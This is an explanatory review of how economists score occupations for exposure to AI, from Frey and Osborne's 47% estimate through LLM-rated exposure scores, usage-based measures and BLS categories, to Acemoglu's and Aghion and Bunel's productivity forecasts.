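# Task-exposure studies as forecasts of AI's effects on productivity and jobs

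## How researchers score jobs for exposure to AI

Task-exposure studies estimate how much of each occupation's work artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up. Researchers break each occupation into tasks, compare the tasks with what the technology can do, and combine these judgments into a score for the occupation. Banks, governments and international organisations use the scores to project productivity, GDP and employment. The method predates chatbots, and Frey and Osborne (2013) used it in *The Future of Employment* to estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Economists have copied, corrected or disputed that estimate ever since.

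Researchers study tasks because a machine usually takes over only part of a worker's job. Hyee, in *Technological change and the labour market*, a chapter for the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich countries), traces the standard version of this idea to the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane. In 2003 they split work into routine tasks, which follow rules that someone could write into a program, and non-routine tasks, which don't. Firms gave record-keeping and calculation to computers, and welding and painting to industrial robots. Work that needed judgment, dexterity or tact seemed too hard to automate. AI can now do a good deal of non-routine mental work, which undermines that division, but economists still study jobs task by task.

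Nearly all task-exposure studies take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that make up each occupation. Labour-market analysts wrote the first entries, and surveys of workers and occupational experts keep them current. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. O*NET describes each occupation with free text specific to the job, such as cashing cheques for patrons for casino cage clerks, and with scales common to all occupations, so researchers can rank a surgeon and a packer on the same trait. The scale for manual dexterity runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to performing open-heart surgery. Because O*NET was not designed to measure automation, researchers have to add their own judgments.

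Exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or substantially speed up. An exposed task may stay the same because no firm has bought the software or because the law requires a human signature. If a firm does adopt the software, the worker may get faster and keep the job, and the firm may hire more people if its product gets cheaper. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) declined to equate "jobs at risk" with job losses because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates demand of its own. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of the probability that anyone will adopt AI.

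All of the scores below measure theoretical exposure, which is based on what AI is thought to be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. They read the O*NET description of each job and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, given plenty of data. They gave an occupation a 1 if the equipment could perform all its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt sure about.

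Next they needed a way to reach the occupations nobody had labelled. They argued that three engineering bottlenecks would hold automation back for a decade or two, and picked nine O*NET traits to stand for them:

| Bottleneck | O*NET traits |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped or awkward work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
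| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

They then fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to the 70 labels. Roughly, the model gives an occupation a probability near 1 if its nine trait scores resemble those of the jobs labelled 1. To test it, they trained the model on half the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. The average accuracy score was 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This high score shows that the workshop's judgments followed a pattern in the nine traits, but not whether those judgments were right.

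Finally, they ran the model on all 702 occupations for which they had data and called those with a probability above 0.7 "high risk". These occupations accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010. Another 19% was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in those below 0.3.

"We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote, and they left wages, the price of capital, regulation and public resistance out of their model. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the high-risk occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. Journalists are therefore not entirely to blame for presenting the number as a forecast.

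The most thorough examination of Frey and Osborne's headline figure is *Behind the headline number*, by Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne. They recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using different probability cut-offs. At 0.7 they got 48%, close to the original figure. The share rises to 64% at 0.5, and falls to 31% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.95. The cut-off matters even though Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and there is no particular reason to prefer 0.7.

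Coelli and Borland had more fundamental objections to the labels. The workshop had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, among them accountants and auditors, even though their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The workshop also assumed that data would be available, which overlooked that collecting data is a real part of many jobs. Of the thirteen non-routine mental occupations that it marked as automatable, twelve score average or above on "getting information".

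In Frey and Osborne's results, manual dexterity averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones, even though dexterity is one of the three bottlenecks and should lower an occupation's score. The most likely explanation is that manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, and those traits dominate the model. Coelli and Borland attribute the problem to the hand-assigned labels, which are unrelated to dexterity. They also doubt that the model can treat a bottleneck as enough on its own to block automation, even if the rest of the job is easy to automate.

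### The OECD's lower figures

Arntz and colleagues, writing for the OECD, objected to the assumption that whole occupations get automated, since people with the same job title often do quite different work. They used PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which individual workers report what they do on the job. They matched Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents, estimated how the scores vary with each person's tasks and with characteristics such as education, pay and firm size, and used the result to predict each worker's probability of automation. Only 9% of American workers were above the same 0.7 threshold. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

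They point out that only 24% of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 98% chance of automation, do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92%, the figure is 4%. These examples assume that contact with other people protects a job, which seems generous. Cashiers talk to customers all day, and shops have still installed self-checkouts.

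Coelli and Borland doubted the 9% as well as the 47%. The PIAAC data sorted workers into just 39 broad occupation groups and covered a fixed list of tasks. Suppose one group contains an occupation scored 0.95 and another scored 0.2, and the workers in both give similar answers to the survey. The model can then do no better than predict about 0.6 for all of them, so none passes the 0.7 threshold. Coelli and Borland think this averaging explains most of the gap between 47% and 9%, and that differences between workers in the same occupation explain little of it. Arntz and colleagues' results are at least consistent with that view, since their scores cluster towards the middle, with fewer workers at either extreme.

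In a later OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) tried to fix the problem by using a finer occupational classification and choosing survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks more closely. The finer codes came from the Canadian sample of PIAAC, which records occupations at the four-digit level, according to Quintini's 2019 slides on *Automation, Skills Use and Training*. On average across 32 countries, 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7, equivalent to more than 66 million workers, according to the summary in IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% of jobs fell between 0.5 and 0.7. For the United States, Hyee reports 10% of jobs above 0.7.

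Better occupation codes raised the American estimate only from 9% to 10%, still far below 47%. Coarse codes are therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the short list of survey tasks could be causing some of the same blurring. The estimates also provide little independent evidence. The OECD teams started from Frey and Osborne's assessment of what machines could do and spread it over workers differently, without asking new experts. If accountants were wrongly labelled in 2013, that error also affects the 9% and 14% estimates.

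### From abilities and patents to language models

Other researchers dropped the question of whether a whole job could disappear and asked how far AI overlaps with the work.

- Felten, Raj and Seamans linked AI applications to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. In the version BLS uses, survey respondents judged whether ten applications were related to those abilities.
- Webb compared the text of patents with the text of job tasks, and produced separate scores for software, robots and AI.
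- Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock wrote a rubric for rating how suitable work activities are for machine learning.

None of these was designed for chatbots. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, adapted the rubric idea for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. Their rubric has become the standard measure, so its wording deserves attention.

A rater imagines a worker of average expertise with a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI model of the day. The question is whether the model would cut the time needed for a task by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There are three possible answers:

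- **No exposure (E0).** The model saves less than half the time, or makes the work worse. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact go here as well.
- **Direct exposure (E1).** The model alone, through a plain chat window, halves the time. Translating, summarising and writing code are typical.
- **Software-dependent exposure (E2).** The model alone would not halve the time, but further software built around it could. Raters marked tasks that need image capabilities separately, and the researchers folded those in here.

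Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because raters could understand it, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated.

Assigning tasks to the E2 class takes a good deal of imagination. Under the instructions, the class applies where it is "easy to imagine" suitable software. One worked example is negotiating contracts, where each side could write down its point of view and feed it to a model to settle the dispute, though many people would have to agree to work that way. Another is prescribing medication, where the model could suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription but a human would still have to decide. Whether such tasks should count as exposed depends on institutions as much as on software.

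The researchers score an occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks. A direct task counts as 1, a software-dependent task as 0.5 and an unexposed task as 0. In most of their calculations, tasks labeled "core" in O*NET get double weight in the average. The researchers also report a low version of the score, which counts software-dependent tasks as 0, and a high version, which counts them as 1.

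A hypothetical job has five equal tasks, of which two are directly exposed, two are software-dependent and one is unexposed. If *w* is the weight on the software-dependent tasks, the job's score is (2 + 2*w*) / 5. The usual weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.6, but changing the weight from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8 without any change in the job or the technology. A count of jobs that are at least half exposed would include this one if *w* were 0.25 or higher.

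The 0.6 is also not the share of the worker's time that AI would save. If the five tasks take equally long and the model exactly halves the time needed for the two direct ones, the worker saves a fifth of the working day.

Counting software-dependent tasks at half weight, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half. Without those tasks, the human ratings put only 3% of workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. With them at full weight, up to 49% of workers have at least half exposed. The abstract of the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, in *Science*, leaves out the half-weighted figure and gives the two ends instead: 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by language models alone, and just over 46% do when current and likely software is included.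 That seems more honest, since the main finding is the gap between the two figures, and nearly all of the higher one depends on software that mostly did not exist in 2023.

The rubric was written for a model that could take in about 2,000 words and could not look up recent facts. It listed summarising longer documents and searching the internet as examples of what extra software might add. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so a rater applying the same definitions today would have to move a number of tasks from software-dependent to direct. BLS notes that the theoretical scores it uses describe AI as it stood no later than mid-2023.

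Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Their human raters knew language models well but did not come from the occupations concerned, and mostly could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. This matters because the same activity can differ between occupations. Executing a financial transaction, for example, is physical work for a casino clerk and computer work for an online merchant. They also used GPT-4 as a second rater, but its ratings changed with the wording of the prompt and did not always agree with the human ones. The biggest worry is the task approach itself, because jobs may depend on tacit skills that no list of tasks records, or on tasks that only make sense in sequence. If the breakdown into tasks misdescribes most work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". They offer no timeline for adoption, and their measure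 does not distinguish automation, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, where it helps the worker do it.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Two international organisations have tried to draw that distinction. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 staff note *Gen-AI*, by Cazzaniga and colleagues, starts from the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans and adds a second score for complementarity. This score uses O*NET data on how much preparation a job requires and on the setting of the work, such as how serious a mistake would be and how much responsibility the worker has for other people. A judge and a telemarketer may both do work that AI can do, but people are much less likely to let unsupervised software pass sentence than make sales calls. The judge is therefore classed among the workers AI may assist, and the telemarketer among those it may replace.

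By this method, almost 40% of workers worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies are in highly exposed occupations. Around half of the exposed workers in advanced economies have high complementarity. Canada's figures are similar, with about 60% of employees exposed and about half of those in jobs that may be highly complementary with AI. However, the IMF draws its line at the median occupation, so "high exposure" means more exposed than the typical occupation, and the 40% does not measure how much work AI can do. The complementarity score is also a judgment about what societies will tolerate, which could change.

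A 2023 study for the International Labour Organization (ILO) used the spread of scores within each job to distinguish potential automation from potential augmentation. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 rate the tasks of each occupation in the international classification from 0 to 1. They saw potential for automation where the average was high and the tasks all scored alike, because little would be left for a person to do. They saw potential for augmentation where the average was lower and the scores varied widely, because AI could take some tasks and leave the worker the others. They put 2.3% of world employment in the automation group and 13% in the augmentation group. The method is indirect, because a mixed set of scores shows only that part of a job would remain, and an employer could still pool the remaining tasks and give them to fewer people.

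The ILO's 2025 update used a much longer list of tasks, and ratings from workers and experts as well as from models. It also replaced the two groups with four grades of exposure. One in four workers worldwide has a job in one of these grades, and 3.3% of all workers are in the top grade, where exposure is high across nearly all of a job's tasks.

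## How exposure scores compare with each other and with recorded AI use

Language models supplied many of the ratings behind these scores, so the scores may depend on which model was used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to the same O*NET tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on the model. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, report that mean exposure in that comparison ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels.

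The share of occupations rated "high risk" varies even more, because small differences in score push many jobs over a cut-off. Yin's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* (Northwestern University) puts the share at 3% under one model and 51% under another. Claude, for instance, rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rates them much lower. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives the share of highly exposed occupations as 14% to 51%, which looks like a slip because those are the figures for mean exposure.

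A single model's labels can also change from run to run. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and over 20% of the labels changed. When they also gave the models relevant news and research passages, fewer than 1.6% changed. The passages made the labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

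Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how employment had changed in more exposed places and jobs. At county level, one set of scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment and another gave a rise too small to distinguish from zero. For individual workers, the estimates varied by a factor of 2.4. The county result is a serious problem for anyone relying on a single model's scores, but it doesn't show that AI's effect on employment reverses when a different model does the rating.

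Yin also told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate". But in a later paper, *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) compared occupation scores from GPT-4 and the same three newer models and found that every pair correlated above 0.88. Some of the differences between the models' task scores probably cancel out when researchers average those scores by occupation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a different rubric and three other models and found correlations of about 0.97 across occupations, although one model gave higher scores overall.

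The models therefore seem to rank jobs by exposure fairly similarly, but their estimates of how exposed each job is differ much more. Employment studies mostly need the ranking, but a forecast that multiplies the exposed share of the economy by a cost saving needs the level of exposure.

### The weight on software-dependent tasks

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tests how much exposure estimates depend on the half weight that Eloundou and colleagues gave to software-dependent tasks. The researchers had seven openly available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs, using a rubric updated for AI systems that can browse the web and work in office software. They released one set of scores that averages the seven models' ratings equally and another that weights them to fit records of Claude use. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations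 scoring above 0.5. The first column uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

| Weight on software-dependent tasks | Eloundou and colleagues | Mouchel and colleagues, equal average | Mouchel and colleagues, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the count rises more than thirteenfold from top to bottom. The newer ratings are less sensitive because only 12% to 24% of tasks fall in the disputed class, depending on the model, compared with 41% in 2023. Most of the seven models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

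Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice that no data can settle, which seems a little too strong. In 2023 raters had to guess what software someone might build, but by 2026 researchers could check whether anyone had built it. How much weight to give software that still doesn't exist remains a matter of choice.

Some occupations' exposure scores changed a lot in the version fitted to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The rubric, the models and the prompts all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the change in scores comes from better AI.

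### Exposure and office work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the leading scores mostly measure cognitive work under another name. Across 773 occupations, an index of cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.85 with Felten, Raj and Seamans' score and 0.70 with Eloundou and colleagues' score. The same two scores' correlations with manual ability are −0.91 and −0.83, respectively. Ogut and Yin got a similar result. They reduced 232 O*NET traits, such as written comprehension and static strength, to one number per occupation without using any information about AI, and that number had a correlation of 0.87 with their combined exposure score.

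A good exposure score should be higher for office jobs, since language models process text and don't do physical work. But this makes it harder for economists to use the score to detect effects of AI. If interest rates or the end of remote working hurt office jobs in the same years, the exposed occupations will do worse regardless of AI's effect.

Webb's patent-based score differs most from the others. Rai found almost no correlation between it and the other two, though Rai also notes that nobody has tested whether it measures the right thing. Ogut and Yin report that estimates of the link between exposure and employment differ by a factor of eleven across six measures, almost entirely because of Webb's. Its estimate is +0.023, while the other five range from −0.197 to −0.262.

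Researchers also keep using old scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces the 2023 ratings through studies published up to 2026, many of them meant to inform policy. Some apply the ratings outside the United States, which requires matching American job codes to local ones. A Danish study could keep only the occupations with a clean match. Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, want measures that researchers update regularly. But Yin and colleagues warn that running the old rubric on a new model changes the rater along with the technology, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

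### Measuring exposure from use

Observed exposure is estimated from records of what people use AI systems for. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known version in March 2026, in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They match Claude traffic to O*NET tasks, counting both chats and requests that other companies' software sends to the model. They then score each task in three steps:

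1. The task must appear at least 100 times in work-related traffic. Otherwise it scores 0.
2. Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it as directly exposed or software-dependent. Otherwise it scores 0.
3. A task that passes both tests scores between 0.5 and 1. It gets 0.5 if people use Claude only to help them with it, and 1 if they hand it over entirely.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes. Suppose a job has four tasks of equal length. Claude does the first outright, which scores 1, and helps with the second, which scores 0.5. The third scores 0 because people rarely use Claude for it. People often use Claude for the fourth, but it also scores 0 because the 2023 raters marked it as unexposed. The job scores (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.38.

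In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Anthropic concludes that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Computer programmers have the highest observed score, at 75%, and 30% of all workers score zero. Legal rules or the need for human checks could explain some of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure. For example, the 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude do it.

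Not all 61 points are room for growth. If people used Claude as an assistant for every task in the category, observed exposure would still be only 50%, because assistance gets half weight. The measure also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or a specialist program. But it can also overstate AI use, because a task counts as covered once it passes the usage threshold, even if most workers who do it have never used AI, so the 33% is not the share of computing work that AI does.

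The second step also prevents observed exposure from independently validating Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, since a task they marked as unexposed scores zero however much people use Claude for it. Claude use before that filter is a better test. About 97% of it falls on tasks the 2023 raters thought feasible, which is good evidence that they could recognise work that language models don't do. They were much worse at predicting which feasible tasks people would use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues tested this on 1,863 feasible tasks, with an accuracy score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2023 ratings scored 0.543. The newer ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67, which is better but still not very good.

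Microsoft's measure, by Tomlinson and colleagues, uses conversations with its Copilot assistant. According to BLS, the researchers match conversations to O*NET's broader work activities, then link those activities to tasks and occupations. They account for how often the AI succeeded and require that it helped with or performed at least a moderate part of the activity. BLS mentions no filter based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so Copilot data should be a more independent check on those ratings.

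Both companies have data only on their own users. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Replacing consumer data with enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimated link between exposure and employment in every release they compared. When they adjusted the data to match the American workforce, the estimate based on Claude data shrank by 93% and the one based on Copilot data by 42%.

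That adjustment may remove too much. Programmers might be over-represented because Claude has unusual customers or because AI is more useful to programmers, and a measure of exposure should capture that greater usefulness. Yin and Ogut partly allow for this by treating the original and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

### What workers report

A survey can reach people who don't use AI at all. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of a national survey of American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey asks for a worker's occupation, shows the ten most important O*NET work activities for that job, and asks which of them the worker regularly does and which they have used generative AI to help with.

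Exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, depending on the score used, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores would suggest. Bick and colleagues think modest technical skills, compliance rules and worries about private data may be holding them back. Workers with a lot of autonomy often use it more than expected. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people doing nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use it, which an occupation-level score can't capture.

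Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because even a large survey includes few people in any one detailed occupation. Ogut and Yin found a rank correlation of 0.28 between their combined exposure score and the same survey's 2024 data on AI use, across 333 occupations. Better data might raise the correlation, but 0.28 is too low for exposure scores to stand in for adoption.

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to classification, because the software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's job. It assigns more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing written material, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract and a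 scientist polishing a paper are both counted under that task. This also makes Yin and Ogut's figures harder to interpret, because some of the "computer occupation" conversations probably come from people in other jobs who are writing a little code.

### Who appears most exposed

Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation fall as pay and education rise. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, reports that older automation measures generally likewise pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs. Newer measures mostly show the opposite. A review of a range of them by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that they converge on high-wage jobs.

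Mouchel and colleagues calculate that average exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, is 0.18 in the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and 0.50 in the highest-paid fifth. However, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, grouped occupations by the same kind of score and found that the median wage rises until exposure reaches 0.4 to 0.5 and then falls, so many of the jobs with the highest scores don't pay especially well.

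Fitting a score to Claude use makes the lowest-paid workers look less exposed to AI. In Mouchel and colleagues' fitted version, exposure among the lowest-paid fifth of workers drops to 0.09, and the share of them in jobs scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% to 0.5%. A retraining programme that used 0.5 as its threshold would exclude nearly all of them. That could be a mistake if low-paid workers rarely appear in Claude's records because they lack access to Claude.

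Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no observed exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47% more on average and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female, and 17.4% of it had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. The comparison leaves out everyone in between. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) also uses Claude data and finds higher exposure among women and among people in well-paid jobs requiring more education. It adds that augmentation tends to go with higher wages and automation with lower ones, so a high score may mean different things for a manager and a clerk.

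The ILO's 2025 figures show the gender gap most clearly, with 4.7% of employed women and 2.4% of employed men worldwide in the top grade of exposure, largely because women hold so many clerical jobs. The ILO's scores are close to Eloundou and colleagues'; *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 after converting both to the same broad occupation groups.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built a forward-looking measure that scores how easily developers could train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives marks for its results. Data entry and payroll clerks rank near the top. Power plant operators and railway conductors rank much higher than they do on general exposure scores, because their work involves little text but has outcomes a computer can check. Exposure peaks in the eighth tenth of the wage distribution and, by seniority,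 among mid-career workers.

### The official American categories

BLS published its AI exposure categories in August 2026 to accompany its employment projections. The categories combine three theoretical measures with the observed measures from Anthropic and Microsoft. The theoretical measures come from Felten, Raj and Seamans; Eloundou and colleagues; and Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou and colleagues' framework. BLS ranks occupations within each measure, takes the median rank across the theoretical measures and across the observed ones, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

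The five sources are not fully independent, since Eisfeldt and colleagues reuse the 2023 framework and Anthropic filters its tasks through the 2023 ratings. Using ranks avoids the disagreement between raters about how exposed jobs are overall, but "very high" exposure then means only high relative to other occupations. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, the categories would stay the same, so a forecaster has to use the raw scores to estimate how much of the economy AI could affect. BLS warns against using the categories as forecasts. It also notes that a low category doesn't make an occupation safe, and that the categories don't separate automation from augmentation.

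## How exposed tasks are turned into productivity and GDP forecasts

To turn exposure scores into a GDP figure, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the exposed work firms will find worth giving to AI, how much cheaper that work will become, and how long the change will take. The most widely discussed version of this calculation is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 2024 paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs projected a 7% rise in global GDP. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and the gap between them is wider on a like-for-like basis.

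### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, the result that a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of the economy and gets 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%. Workers and capital also move between activities as prices change, but when the saving is small these knock-on effects are too small to matter. The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Because it is an approximation for small changes, it can't rule out large ones, and Acemoglu's answer is small because his inputs are small. There are four of them:

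1. AI could affect 20% of work. Acemoglu takes GPT-4's task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, keeps the tasks where AI could do more than half of the activities involved, and weights occupations by their total wages.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI will cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%, the average result of two experiments.
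4. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so the 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall.

The calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%. That is the total after ten years, and it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. An earlier draft put the total at 0.71%, and Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) noted that this was not an annual rate. The difference appears to come from the fourth input, since critics who worked from the draft quote a labour share of 0.57, which gives 0.71%.

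Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success and simple rules for achieving it. He classed about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy, including transcribing and keeping records, and the rest as hard, including diagnosing and advising. He assumed a labour saving of 7% for the hard tasks, half of what one of the experiments had found in customer service. This lowers the total to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, but the total would still be nearly 0.5% if AI saved no labour on the hard tasks.

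GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when productivity goes up. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. Acemoglu puts that share at 0.43, so the 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP, and the 0.53% gain becomes 0.93%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, the GDP gain could reach 1.56%. Households don't get the full benefit of this extra growth, because they have to give up some consumption to pay for the investment.

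The second input is the weakest because it comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applies it to every kind of exposed task. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no equivalent figure for language models. Whether a bakery would save money by installing cameras is a poor guide to whether a law firm would save money with a chatbot subscription, which needs far less equipment.

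### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and got a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times his. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's result with only one input changed to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
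| Share of exposed work where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Ten-year TFP gain with all four | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Aghion and Bunel reasonably object to keeping the 23% fixed for ten years. They read it as the share of vision tasks where AI is profitable at current costs, so fixing it assumes that AI gets no cheaper over the decade. If costs fall by 22% a year, which is one estimate for computing, the share reaches about 50%. Acemoglu anticipated this objection. He argues that cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of a task proportionally, since firms also pay for programming and data. By his calculation, a 10% annual fall in the cost of the whole task would raise the share only to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

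Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60% is much harder to defend, and it affects their result the most. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that scores occupations by the abilities they need. Like the International Monetary Fund's 60% for advanced economies, it is a share of workers in highly exposed occupations, but Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of tasks. Replacing it with Acemoglu's 20% and keeping their other three inputs gives a gain of about 0.23 percentage points a year, more than three times Acemoglu's estimate but only a third of theirs.

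They give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which studies supply the inputs. They also made an estimate that doesn't use exposure scores. The gain is 0.8 points a year if AI raises productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe. This estimate depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies. Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, also started from Acemoglu's method and arrived at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on himaginary's Japanese economics blog (2025).

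### What the formula leaves out

Another objection is that Acemoglu counts only savings on tasks people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a rebuttal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he sets aside the most important ways AI could raise growth, including faster research. Aghion and Bunel say their own figure could be a lower bound because AI may also automate the production of ideas. Better research could permanently raise the growth rate of productivity, rather than raising productivity once as savings on existing tasks do.

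Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter more than cost savings. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks the industry is focusing on automation and on making money from personal data. Some new tasks may also do harm. In a deliberately speculative example, manipulative advertising, addictive social media and security attacks add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He also considers large scientific advances unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. These opinions about the industry and about timing are reasonable, but his formula doesn't support them. The 0.66% is best read as an estimate of savings on existing tasks, although he calls it an upper bound on AI's medium-term effect.

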